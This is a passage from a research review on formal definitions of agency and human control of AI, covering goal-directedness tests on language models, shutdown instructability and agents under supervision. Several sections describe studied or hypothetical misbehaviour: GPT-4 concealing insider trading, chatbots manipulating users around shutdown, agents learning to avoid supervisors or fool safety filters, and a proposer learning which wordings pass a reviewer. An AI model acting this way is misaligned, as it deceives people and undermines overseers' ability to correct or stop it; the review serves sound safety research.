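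They compare three voting systems. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) system, citizens report their preferences, and the country picks the level that maximises their total utility. Payments make truthful reporting each citizen's best strategy. Under median voting, the country picks the median of the citizens' preferred levels. Under a random dictator, one citizen drawn by lot decides for the country.

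| Voting system | Average error, countries as agents | Average error, baseline | Change in error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

A good result for VCG was guaranteed because the sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as a single citizen's utility. A country can therefore be modeled exactly as one agent, and the remaining error comes from training. The median result is more informative because it had no such guarantee.

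The random dictator result is harder to interpret. In any one vote, the country behaves like a rational agent with the dictator's preferences, but those preferences change with every draw. The method predicts a single pollution level for each country, which can't match an outcome that depends on a lottery. A model in which the country's preferences were random might have done better.

The comparison also leaves out an important alternative, a neural network that predicts pollution directly, without agents. Such a network might have done as well. The baseline ignores the interventions, so beating it shows that the model captures how pollution responds to them, but not that treating countries as agents helped. Jørgensen and colleagues describe the simulation as a proof of concept and say they put simplicity ahead of realism.

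### Is agency relative to the modeller?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) draw a much broader conclusion from examples like the thermometer. They define agency by four conditions, based largely on work by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and his co-authors, and argue that checking each condition requires first making a choice that the system itself doesn't dictate. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

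| Condition | What the observer must choose | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system has a boundary | Where the system ends | Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, which could be part of the person or not |
| It is the source of its actions | The variables of the causal model | The dependence on variables that Kenton and colleagues acknowledge |
| It has a goal | What makes a goal meaningful | A broken thermostat that always gives 20° could have the goal of 20° |
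| It adapts | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs but stays the same rule |

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is always relative to a frame, and they call the choice of frame arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof to future work.

The thermometer example supports the claim that a label is relative to the choice of variables, but not the claim that this choice is arbitrary. The full model and the model without the blueprint label the thermometer differently, but they predict the same result for every experiment that both can describe. In contrast, a model that includes only the number of approvals gives wrong answers when only one reviewer's approval counts. We can therefore reject some choices of variables on the evidence, but those that remain may still give different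 labels while making the same predictions.

The same reply works against many of the pointless goals that Abel and colleagues mention. If a thermostat had the goal of keeping the room at 20°, it would choose another setting after somebody rewired the heater to run five degrees too hot, which a broken thermostat wouldn't do. Abel and colleagues note that a system's behaviour doesn't determine its goal "without intervention". A constant utility is consistent with behaviour under every intervention, but only because it predicts nothing.

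We can't always choose a single frame by prediction alone, though. The two-agent and one-agent models of the actor-critic system are both correct, and the choice between them depends on whether anybody needs to ask about the critic. With approximate models, someone also has to decide how much error is acceptable and which interventions to test. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but they suggest predictive or explanatory power as one possible principle, so their view may be close to this one.

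Ohmura and colleagues reject the whole approach. They count the work of Kenton and colleagues among external accounts of agency, which they say vary with the level of agency the observer assumes and don't explain what inside the system starts an action. They propose a two-level model in which discrete states, such as beliefs and desires, change by their own laws and set targets, and feedback control then moves the physical parts of the system towards those targets. If they are right, who acts doesn't depend on anyone's choice of variables.

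The complaint is not entirely fair to Kenton and colleagues, whose experiments change mechanisms rather than just predict behaviour. Ohmura and colleagues also object that experiments can't establish causation between levels, because nobody can change a coarse description of brain activity, such as an EEG, without also changing the neurons. But a causal abstraction requires only that the two descriptions agree, not that the coarse level acts on the fine one. Ohmura and colleagues' own proposal is a mathematical model of what an agent could be, and it gives no procedure for finding the decision in an actual person or machine.

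### Naming one node

A control requirement has to name one variable as the person's decision, so whoever writes it can't stay neutral. If Abel and colleagues are right, naming that variable means little without the full list of variables, so the requirement must include the list. Otherwise, two competent auditors using different lists could reach opposite verdicts on the same system without either making a mistake.

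If a model is judged by how well it predicts, the writer of a requirement can choose the model's variables by asking which interventions the requirement has to withstand. Suppose one worry is that somebody will alter the message between the person and the machine. The model then needs separate variables for the person's answer and the recorded command. A model with only the command can't represent the alteration, so it is too coarse, however well it predicts everything else. In the model with both variables, the answer is labeled the decision node as long as the command merely copies it.

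Ohmura and colleagues hold that the decision takes place inside the person, and that any variable an auditor can record is at best evidence of it. Even so, if a more detailed model moves the label from the click to the person's motor cortex, the requirement can go on using the click, because the decision is still the person's. The change matters for control when a new variable moves the label outside the person, as with the clerk whose supervisor dictated the answers. An auditor who suspects this can add the supervisor's order to the model, hold it fixed, and check whether the clerk's rule still adapts.

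That check presupposes that we know where the person ends, so the question raised by Bohr's stick matters in practice. A standing rule that someone wrote last month to approve certain commands could count as an extension of that person or as a separate device. A detailed causal model would show when they wrote the rule, what they knew at the time and whether they would change it if the consequences changed. But it wouldn't settle whether the rule counts as the person's approval, so the requirement has to specify whether it does.

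## Is a trained AI model with fixed weights a decision-maker?

Kenton and colleagues argue that a trained model with fixed weights generally isn't a decision-maker, because it doesn't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and developers usually fix them before people start using the model. Kenton and colleagues compare such a model to a thermostat. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat still switches it on in the cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, a frozen policy from reinforcement learning wouldn't adapt to such a change, but retraining it in the changed world would produce a different policy. Kenton and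 colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but not the frozen policy on its own.

They see this as an insight, since simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever created them. But it is inconvenient for an auditor who wants to know who is deciding today, because training may have ended months ago at another company.

The verdict also fits thermostats better than language models. We can tell a language model, as we can tell a person, that the consequences of its actions have changed, and it may change its plan within the same conversation while its weights stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning.

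### Three programs looking for cheese

Suppose three programs with frozen weights replace the mouse. Each starts in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. An episode is ten attempts, and the cheese stays on the same side throughout. The floor is either normal or reversing. A reversing floor sends the program to the side opposite the one it chose.

- The left-goer always goes left, because the cheese was always there in training.
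- The cheese-follower sees the cheese and goes towards it.
- The reasoner also sees the cheese, but it remembers earlier attempts in the episode and works out what its moves do.

The table shows how often each program finds the cheese in ten attempts:

| Floor | Cheese | Left-goer | Cheese-follower | Reasoner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| normal | left | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| normal | right | 0 | 10 | 10 |
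| reversing | left | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| reversing | right | 10 | 0 | 9 |

The left-goer fails the adaptation test, and its perfect score in the last row is luck. The cheese-follower moves differently when the cheese moves, but it always follows the same rule, "go to the side where the cheese is". A modeller who left what the program sees out of the model might think its rule had changed. Checking the purpose condition would correct this mistake. If a chute delivers the program to the right-hand square whatever it does, the program still turns towards the cheese, so it isn't turning because of what the turn achieves.

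Whether the reasoner's moves are decisions depends on what counts as one run. If a run is a whole episode, each move has incoming arrows from the earlier moves and their results. The mechanism of a move is then the function that maps the network's inputs so far to its next move, and the weights fix this function. Reversing the floor changes the function's inputs but not the function, so there is no arrow between mechanisms, and so the moves are not decisions.

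If a run is a single attempt, the mechanism is the rule the program has learned by the later attempts. That rule is "move towards the cheese" on a normal floor and "move away from the cheese" on a reversing one, so it responds to how the floor works. The moves are then decisions, provided the program stops responding to the cheese once it learns that its moves have no effect.

Kenton and colleagues' derivation of mechanisms supports treating each attempt as a run. The code of their bandit algorithm is also fixed, so if responding to earlier rewards counts as adaptation for that program, it should count for a network with fixed weights too. One could even describe a person as a fixed function from everything they have perceived to what they do next.

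Whether a model with fixed weights counts as a decision-maker therefore depends on the modeller's frame. For a control requirement, it makes sense to choose the timescale on which consequences can change while the component is in use. If the backups fail on Tuesday and the model can detect this, the auditor needs to know whether it behaves differently on Wednesday, even if nobody will retrain it until next year.

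### What a fixed policy must know in order to adapt

A network that performs well under changes that were absent from its training must have learned a good deal about how its environment works. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this claim. The agent in the proof receives a description of a change as part of its input and has to choose well without retraining. The changes are local interventions, which fix, shift or flip a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the other variables, and random mixtures of these interventions.

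By their Theorem 1, anyone who knew the agent's optimal policy under every such change could reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility. For example, suppose the mouse can step onto either side square without slipping. It can't see the cheese, but it has learned that the cheese is on the right 80% of the time. We tell it that we will move the cheese to the left with probability w. Going right then succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − w), so the mouse goes right when w is below 0.375 and left when w is above it. An observer who knows only where the mouse switches can calculate the original probability that the cheese is on the right, 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8. The proof uses switches like this one to recover how every relevant variable depends on its causes, even if the agent never observes that variable.

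The theorem holds for almost all decision problems that meet two assumptions. The best policy must depend on the environment, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to adapt to, and the agent's choice must not influence its utility through the environment. Theorem 2 covers imperfect agents. If the agent's expected utility is always within δ of the best possible, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the reconstructed model may miss weak causal links. Theorem 3 shows the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to work out nearly optimal policies.

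The assumption about influence excludes even the mouse on ice, whose choice matters only through its position. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, says that this assumption limits the result to a very small set of tasks. It also excludes a smart sprinkler, which affects how wet the lawn is and is rewarded accordingly. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to tasks where actions affect the environment. The agent in Richens and Everitt's theorems must also do well under local interventions on every environment variable, which is a demanding requirement for a real AI model. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes would reveal a less complete causal model.

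Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can observe all of them, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. An observer can then estimate from the agent's policy the probability P that an action in one state leads to another state, with an error of at most

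√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

On the icy floor, P is 0.75. An agent with δ = 0.1 must encode P to within 0.22 if it can pursue 10-step goals, 0.065 for 100-step goals and 0.020 for 1,000-step goals. Even an agent with δ = 0.9 must encode P to within 0.061 if it can pursue 1,000-step goals.

In the proof, we let the agent choose between two incompatible subgoals and observe which one it pursues. For instance, we could make the mouse bet on whether it will end up on the right at most k times or more than k times in 100 attempts to go right. A competent mouse would change its bet when k is around 75, which tells us how slippery the floor is.

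Richens and colleagues also tested the idea on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. They still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agent had learned to handle.

This theorem doesn't cover environments that the agent sees only in part. It shows that the policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. Richens and colleagues also prove that the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not reveal anything about these probabilities. So the theorem gives us no reason to expect a world model inside a filter that learned only to get the next verdict right.

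Neither result shows that any particular AI model is a decision-maker. They show what information a system must contain if it adapts or pursues many goals, but a system can contain a lot of information about the world without pursuing any goal, as a good weather simulator does. The results still make it hard to argue that fixed weights prevent a network from adapting, because the policies in both theorems are fixed functions. Richens and Everitt, who also worked on *Discovering Agents*, cite that paper's definition of an agent and apply it to policies that adapt without retraining.

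The difference between the two results also matters for testing. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. A language model that can follow a wide range of instructions might therefore still fail when its actions start to have different effects.

### Measuring goal-directedness by degree

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the graded measure by MacDermott and colleagues described earlier, avoids having to decide whether in-context learning counts as a change of mechanism. For a policy π and a utility U, the formula is

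MEG(π) = max over π\* of E[Σ (log π\*(D | what the agent observes) − log(1/k))]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions D, and k is the number of options at each decision. The expectation is over what happens when the system follows π. The maximum is over the model policies π\*, one for each level of competence. For a single decision, a model policy chooses option d in situation s with probability proportional to exp(β × E[U | d, s]). The policy chooses at random when β is zero, pursues the goal almost perfectly when β is large and positive, and avoids the goal when β is negative.

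Suppose the cheese is equally often on either side and the floor is normal. The left-goer moves towards the cheese half the time, so no model policy predicts it better than a coin toss does, and it scores 0 on this measure. The cheese-follower and the reasoner both score log 2, or 0.69. On a reversing floor, the reasoner finds the cheese in 90% of attempts and scores 0.37. The cheese-follower never finds the cheese but still scores 0.69, because a policy that reliably defeats a goal is as predictable as one that reliably achieves it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this could make the score negative for policies that do worse than chance.

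So the cheese-follower gets a high MEG score even though it is not a decision-maker under the adaptation test. To use MEG as evidence of adaptation, an auditor has to compare scores before and after the consequences change. The auditor also needs the signed version of MEG to detect that the cheese-follower does not adapt.

Multiplying a utility by a constant doesn't change its MEG score, and the score is zero for any utility that the decisions can't affect. But the maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options, so raw scores from tasks of different sizes aren't comparable. If the analyst doesn't know the goal, they can search over a class of utilities, for example to test whether a content recommender is pushing its users' preferences in any direction. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a simpler measure, based on whether a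 policy is close to optimal for many reward functions that give rewards in only a few situations. They tried it in toy environments.

### Tests on language models

A system may miss its goal because it lacks the skill or because it doesn't use the skill it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these. They define goal-directedness as

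GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance given the model's capabilities − random performance)

One of their tasks is to build the highest possible tower from two of four blocks. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm tall, so a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm, and a tower of the tallest two averages 17 cm. Suppose a model would average 16.8 cm if it fully used its measuring skill, but its towers actually average 16.2 cm. Its score is then (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or 0.67.

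To estimate capabilities, Everitt and colleagues gave each model the parts of a task separately, such as estimating the height of one block. They then simulated how well the model would do on the whole task if it did each part as well as it had separately. In March and April 2025, they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times with three blocks, 30 times with four and 30 times with five. Besides the high tower, the tasks were to plan two towers of nearly equal height, to build them despite random errors and distracting text, and to do all this without knowing the blocks' heights in advance.

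Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The most common failure was taking too few measurements. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, so a model that measures an 8 cm and an 8.5 cm block once each will put them in the wrong order about a third of the time. With ten measurements of each, the error rate drops to about 9%. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower.

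The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of each model. The score also differs from skill. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a tower to order, but no better than the others when they also had to plan it. The approach assumes that a model uses more of its ability on a short task than on a long one. If it used equally little on both, it would still look fully goal-directed. The scores are weak evidence about current systems, because the models are old and Everitt and colleagues had to leave out reasoning models, which kept making up the environment's replies.

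One part of the study comes close to an adaptation test. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". The first message somewhat improved the towers the model built, and the second made them worse. Taken literally, the second message means that the answer has no consequences, so an agent would have no reason to keep measuring. But a model that only matched the tone of its instructions would also do worse, so this result doesn't show whether the model was adapting to the consequences or matching the tone.

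*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines how stable such behaviour is. The researchers first checked what their agent was capable of, then varied its environment and gave it tasks with several goals. The agent coped with changes that left the difficulty the same, and with goals that were only steps towards another goal. But it was sensitive to goal-like cues that were irrelevant to the task. The researchers also used simple models called probes to look for information about the goal in the network's internal activity, before and after the agent reasoned.

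The adaptation test would be easy to run on a language model. An experimenter could give the model the ten-attempt cheese game in hundreds of fresh conversations, reverse the floor in half of them, and compare the later moves. To check the purpose condition, they could tell the model that its moves have no effect and then move the cheese. But given the sensitivity to irrelevant cues, the model might respond to the wording of a prompt instead of the consequences it describes, so the experiment needs a control group in which the wording changes just as much but the consequences stay the same.

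### Whose objective is it?

Even a clear pass would not show where the goal came from. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) raises this problem for research on whether language models deceive people. Someone who reads out a misleading script may deceive a listener, but the strategy came from whoever wrote the script. Shkolnikov calls the mistake of crediting a model with a strategy that came from its prompt or training "emergence misattribution."

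The main example is an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and concealed this from its boss. The prompt didn't tell the model to lie, but supplied the role and the pressure to perform, and changing the instructions greatly changed how often the model made the trade. Shkolnikov concludes that the experiment shows a model continuing a story coherently, but not that it had a deceptive aim of its own.

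Shkolnikov also proposes comparing false answers that bring an advantage with false answers that don't, a check that resembles the adaptation test. If a model denies trades it made but doesn't confess to trades it didn't make, the advantage of misleading the listener probably contributes to its answers. In experiments on two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov found deceptive-looking behaviour that lacked the proposed mechanism. Other interventions gave direct evidence that what the listener knows can affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer. Shkolnikov thinks even this evidence doesn't establish that the model is the agent behind the deception.

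The same doubt applies to the block-tower experiment. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only how well the models pursued the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained the models to give short answers and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times, so a model that stops after one measurement may be competently pursuing the developers' goal.

The adaptation test doesn't depend on where a goal came from. An employee who pursues the employer's goals still makes decisions, and so does the mouse, whose appetite for cheese came from evolution. The goal's origin does matter for working out whose purposes the decision serves. Shkolnikov is right that behaviour in one setting can't show that origin, but further experiments can help. The model is serving a goal supplied by the prompt's writer if changing the prompt redirects its behaviour, and one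 supplied by the developer if the behaviour stays the same under every prompt and changes only with retraining.

Asking the model about its own decisions is a poor substitute for these experiments. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a model is asked to secretly pick a number from 1 to 10, reply only "DONE", and reveal the number several turns later. Suppose the software always selects the model's most likely next word until the final answer, and only then selects at random. All conversations are identical up to that point, yet the final answers can differ, so the model can't have settled on a number earlier. An AI reviewer's explanation of why it approved a command has the same weakness, because the model produces the explanation after the approval.

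### Drawing the AI component

An analyst who includes an AI component in a causal model has to draw it as either a decision or a fixed channel, meaning a chance node whose rule stays the same when the consequences change. Either choice can be wrong. In the approval example, 2% of commands are harmful, and passing a command is worth 0.78 on average with backups and −1.02 without them. A filter with fixed weights might pass every command and be unable to learn about the backups. If the analyst draws this filter as a decision with the person's utility, the model predicts that it will block every command once the backups are off, for an average of 0. The filter actually keeps passing commands, for an average of −1.02.

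The opposite mistake is to draw an adaptive component as a channel. Suppose a language model proposes the commands and can see which ones the reviewer rejects. If the model learns in context which wordings get through, a stricter reviewer may stop no more harmful commands than the old one did. An analyst who treats the model's rule as fixed will miss this possibility and predict that the stricter reviewer receives the same proposals and stops more of the harmful ones.

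When the evidence doesn't settle the label, the analyst can choose the one that makes the safety argument harder to make. The analyst should treat a component as fixed if the argument relies on it adapting helpfully, as with the filter, and draw it as a decision if adaptation would undermine the argument, as with the proposer. The analyst should also check separately for retraining, as with the recommender. If the developer retrains a filter on last month's approvals, the diagram needs an arrow from people's rule for approving commands to the filter's mechanism.

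## How do formal definitions of human control use the person's decision?

Every formal definition of human control has a variable, or part of one, for the person's choice. The definitions differ in how they model that variable and what they assume about its source. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives the most developed definition, which concerns the simplest kind of control, the ability to shut an AI system down.

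### The shutdown problem

In Carey and Everitt's running example, engineers have trained a chatbot to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. Whether the person benefits from these conversations depends on the person's latent values (L), which the chatbot can't observe directly. The chatbot decides how to shape the conversation (D₁) and how to respond (D₂) to the person's request (H). H = 0 is a request to shut down, S = 0 means that the chatbot has shut down, and U is the person's utility.

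In general, a shutdown problem is an influence diagram with a path D₁ ⇢ H ⇢ D₂ ⇢ S ⇢ U, where each dashed arrow can pass through other variables. D₂ and S are separate because a system may be unable to shut down even if it tries, for instance if it has already created other programs that keep running. The diagram can also have a path from H to S that avoids D₂, as when the person unplugs the system.

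Carey and Everitt draw D₁ and D₂ as decision nodes but the person's request, H, as a chance node (they say "structure node"), because they focus on the agent's decision problem. This lets them cover people who respond in any way. An earlier model based on the assistance game covered only people who are rational, or rational with some random error.

The drawback is that the person's rule for making requests stays fixed when the chatbot's policy changes. But someone who has used a well-behaved chatbot for a year may stop watching for trouble. Carey and Everitt describe their version of control as a joint property of the agent, a particular person and the interaction between them, so an analyst should recheck the person's behaviour for each new policy.

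### The three conditions

Carey and Everitt call a policy π shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions. Let U₀ be the person's utility when something forces the system to shut down.

- The policy is obedient: P^π(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The system always shuts down when H is set to 0.
- It ensures vigilance: P^π(C = 0) = 1, where C is 0 if the person is vigilant and 1 otherwise. A vigilant person requests shutdown (H = 0) whenever E^π[U | what the person observes] < E^π[U₀ | what the person observes].
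- It is cautious: E^π[U₀] ≥ 0. On average, a shutdown leaves the person no worse off than a neutral level of utility.

Caution rules out agents that make themselves too indispensable to switch off. Suppose the person would lose 3 by leaving such an agent on and 5 by switching it off. A vigilant person would then leave it on. In a weak form of instructability, the system only has to obey the requests that the person actually makes under the policy, that is, P^π(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0.

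To see how the conditions work, suppose the person is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1 from the conversation, and gets 0 if the chatbot shuts down. The person knows which case applies and requests shutdown when they would lose 1. If the chatbot manipulates them, they request the opposite. The chatbot's possible policies include respecting the person and obeying, or manipulating them and doing the opposite of what they say.

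| | Respect and obey | Manipulate and invert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obedient | yes | no |
| Ensures vigilance | yes | yes |
| Cautious | yes | yes |
| Person's expected utility | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same, if the person gains 1 from being obeyed and loses 1 otherwise | 1 | −1 |

The manipulated person counts as vigilant because vigilance requires a shutdown request only when the agent would otherwise do harm by continuing, and this chatbot shuts down in the bad case anyway. A device that always requests shutdown would also be vigilant. So the condition concerns what H does for the person's welfare, and meeting it doesn't show that H expresses the person's own judgement.

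### What the theorems guarantee

Carey and Everitt prove that shutdown instructability protects the user from harm, in the sense that expected utility is never negative (their Proposition 6). The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any situation in which, given what the person observes, continuing is worse than shutting down.
2. By vigilance, the person requests shutdown, so H = 0.
3. By obedience, the system shuts down, and the person gets the utility of a shutdown.
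4. In all other situations, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. Averaging over situations gives E[U] ≥ E[U₀], which is at least 0 by caution.

The proof also shows that the system shuts down whenever it needs to, a weaker property that Carey and Everitt call shutdown alignment. Its definition doesn't include the person's request, so a system can satisfy it by working out what the person wants and ignoring what they say, as the manipulating chatbot does. A system that is both shutdown aligned and cautious is still beneficial.

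Under some conditions, an agent can be shutdown aligned only by letting the person give a good instruction and then following it. By Theorem 10, a shutdown-aligned policy is weakly shutdown instructable if it doesn't always shut down, its second decision determines whether it shuts down, it is cautious, and it is uncertain enough about the person's values. The last condition means that whenever the person has requested shutdown or failed to be vigilant, the agent can't rule out that shutdown is the better option. An agent that learns the person's values well enough no longer meets this condition and can be shutdown aligned without the person's instruction.

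The guarantee about autonomy uses non-obstruction, which Alexander Turner proposed in 2020. It concerns whether a person would still be in control after changing their mind. The definition covers pairs of changes, one to the person's utility function and one to the rule by which they make requests. For example, someone who comes to dislike the chatbot might start asking it to shut down. A policy is non-obstructive for a set of such pairs if, after every pair of changes in the set, the person does at least as well under the policy as under a forced shutdown.

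Carey and Everitt prove in Theorem 14 that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for all pairs of changes that preserve vigilance. To show that disobedience leads to obstruction, they take a situation where the agent might disobey, make the person request shutdown there, and attach a large enough loss to disobedience. To show the same for a lapse in vigilance, they attach the loss to cases where the system keeps running although the person should have stopped it.

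Shutdown alignment does not provide this protection, as Carey and Everitt's counterexample in the last row of the table above shows. If the person simply wants the chatbot to obey, the manipulating chatbot gives them −1, while a forced shutdown would give them 0 on average. So the two policies look equally good until the person's values change, even though only one leaves the person in control.

### Where the proofs need the person

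The proof about harm would work equally well if a classifier produced H. It requires that H be 0 in the right situations, that the system respond, and that U be the person's utility. A classifier that saw the same information and stopped every harmful case would satisfy these conditions. Obedience doesn't depend on the source of H either, because do(H = 0) replaces whatever normally determines H.

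It matters for autonomy whether the person or something else produces H. In the proof of Theorem 14, obedience still holds after any change to the rule for H, again because do(H = 0) overrides that rule. Vigilance holds only by assumption, since the theorem covers only changes that preserve it. A person who comes to dislike the chatbot will probably start asking it to shut down, so vigilance can still hold. But a classifier trained on the person's old requests will keep letting the chatbot talk, and the person will get −1 instead of the 0 from a shutdown, even though the chatbot obeys H perfectly. The theorem doesn't apply here because the change has broken vigilance. So when something other than the person produces H, the guarantee of autonomy covers few of the person's possible changes of mind.

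The conditions allow the agent some influence over H. By contrast, Nate Soares and co-authors required in 2015 that a "corrigible" system, among other things, not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers. Carey and Everitt chose conditions on behaviour instead of intent because behaviour is easier to test. They acknowledge that a shutdown-instructable agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as the total effect is positive. It might also manipulate a person into being vigilant.

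They also claim that an agent that meets the conditions can't avoid shutdown by threatening or deceiving the person or withholding information. This seems too strong for withholding information. In the approval example with backups, suppose that the AI system could show the person which commands are harmful but doesn't. Approving everything is still worth 0.78 per command on average, so a vigilant person never rejects anything, and the system meets all three conditions. If the person had known which commands were harmful, they would have rejected that 2% and raised the average to 0.98. Vigilance depends on what the person observes, which the agent's first decision can affect.

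### Training systems to accept shutdown

Carey and Everitt use their conditions to compare four algorithms, each of which gives the agent a different relation to H:

| Algorithm | How the agent treats the request | What still has to hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utility indifference | It gets compensation for a shutdown request, so its first decision assumes that H = 1 | Indifference keeps the person vigilant, and no first decision makes obedience impossible |
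| Causal indifference | It prepares for both requests as if something outside the system set H | Indifference keeps the person vigilant |
| Assistance game | It uses H as evidence about the person's values | The agent learns those values correctly |
| Constrained optimisation | It pursues its task subject to the three conditions | The designer can calculate vigilance and caution |

The first two algorithms remove the agent's incentive to influence the request, but neither gives it a reason to inform the person, so an indifferent agent may let the person make a bad request. The fourth algorithm, Carey and Everitt's own, guarantees instructability if an instructable policy exists. Applying it directly requires the person's true utility function, and a designer who had that could maximise it instead. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan in front of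 the person, but do not settle how close these come to vigilance with probability one.

### Overriding an agent's action

Shutting a system down is only one way to override it. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, model overrides in general by adding a function, P_A(a | π, s), to the standard model of reinforcement learning. It gives the probability that the system executes action a in state s when its policy is π. Without overrides, this is the probability that the policy picks a. A supervisor can change this probability by interrupting the system, or by inspecting the policy and letting the system proceed only if satisfied with it. They call this model a modified-action Markov decision process.

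Whether the system learns to avoid its supervisor depends on the learning algorithm. Suppose that a robot earns 10 by taking a short route and 8 by taking a long one, but a supervisor on the short route stops it half the time, leaving it with nothing. An algorithm that maximises the reward the robot actually receives values the short route at 5, so the robot takes the long route and avoids the supervisor. Q-learning values each action as if the robot's later choices will go ahead, so it values the short route at 10 and the robot takes it. With Sarsa, another common algorithm, the robot learns to avoid the supervisor if the algorithm learns from the action that the robot executes next, but not if it learns from the action that its policy would have picked.

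Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways a system can avoid intervention. It can steer towards places with less oversight, as this robot does, or change its policy so that the supervisor doesn't intervene, for example by making a neural network look more interpretable than it is. They mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to fool a filter meant to block its dangerous actions. Q-learning gives a system no incentive to avoid intervention in either way, but a Q-learning robot also won't learn to avoid damage to its own motors, which the model also treats as a modification of the robot's actions.

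So the person has no variable of their own in this model. Their choice is part of P_A, which could equally describe a supervisor, an automated filter or a faulty motor. Langlois and Everitt draw P_A as a chance node with an arrow into the policy, Π, which is the decision node. Both P_A and Π are rules, but they appear in the same graph as the states and rewards of a single run. Kenton and colleagues correct the diagram by separating the rules from the variables of a single run. In their version, the agent's choice at each step is a decision D, and the action after any override is a chance variable X. The rule for overriding is the mechanism of X, and the arrow described earlier goes from this mechanism to the agent's decision rule.

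The corrected diagram still treats the supervisor as part of the environment, but it makes the adaptation test possible. If the experimenter makes the short route safe and tells everyone, a supervisor who cares about safety will stop interrupting there, while a faulty motor will keep failing. If the rule for overriding passes the test, X is a decision and the supervisor is a second agent. This also affects the predictions, because a supervisor who notices that the robot now takes the long route can move there, lowering that route's value to 4. An analysis that keeps P_A fixed won't account for this move.

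### Human power as the ability to reach many goals

Another group of definitions measures how much a person could achieve, whatever they happened to want. In Heitzig and Potham (2025), *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, a person's power in a given state is

W = log₂ Σ (probability of reaching g if the person pursues g)^ζ

The sum runs over the person's possible goals g, and ζ is a number above 1, usually 2, that gives more weight to reliable success. Someone who can choose among k goals and reach any of them for certain has log₂ k bits of power. Because the sum is over goals rather than actions, ten buttons that all do the same thing give the person no more power than one.

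In the approval case, suppose the two goals are that a command runs and that it doesn't. A person whose answer always takes effect has 1 bit of power. If they click the wrong button 10% of the time, they have log₂(2 × 0.9²), or about 0.70 bits. If a classifier decides instead and passes 98% of commands whatever the person wants, the person has log₂(0.98² + 0.02²), or about −0.06 bits. The measure therefore falls when the person loses control, but only if the modeller treats the right variable as the person's action. If the modeller uses the recorded command, the modelled person picks the command that suits each goal, and the result is 1 bit even when the classifier decides.

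Heitzig and Potham intend an AI system to calculate this measure and increase it without forming beliefs about what people want. The system therefore needs a model of what a person would do in pursuit of each goal. Their 2025 model mixes habit with imperfectly rational choice. It also assumes that people expect the worst of any action that the system hasn't ruled out. They say they include this last assumption to give the system a reason to make binding commitments, not for realism. The variable for the person's choice is thus partly a design tool, and real people may not behave as modeled. In a small simulated world with a simulated person, a robot trained this way fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the person's way in all five training runs.

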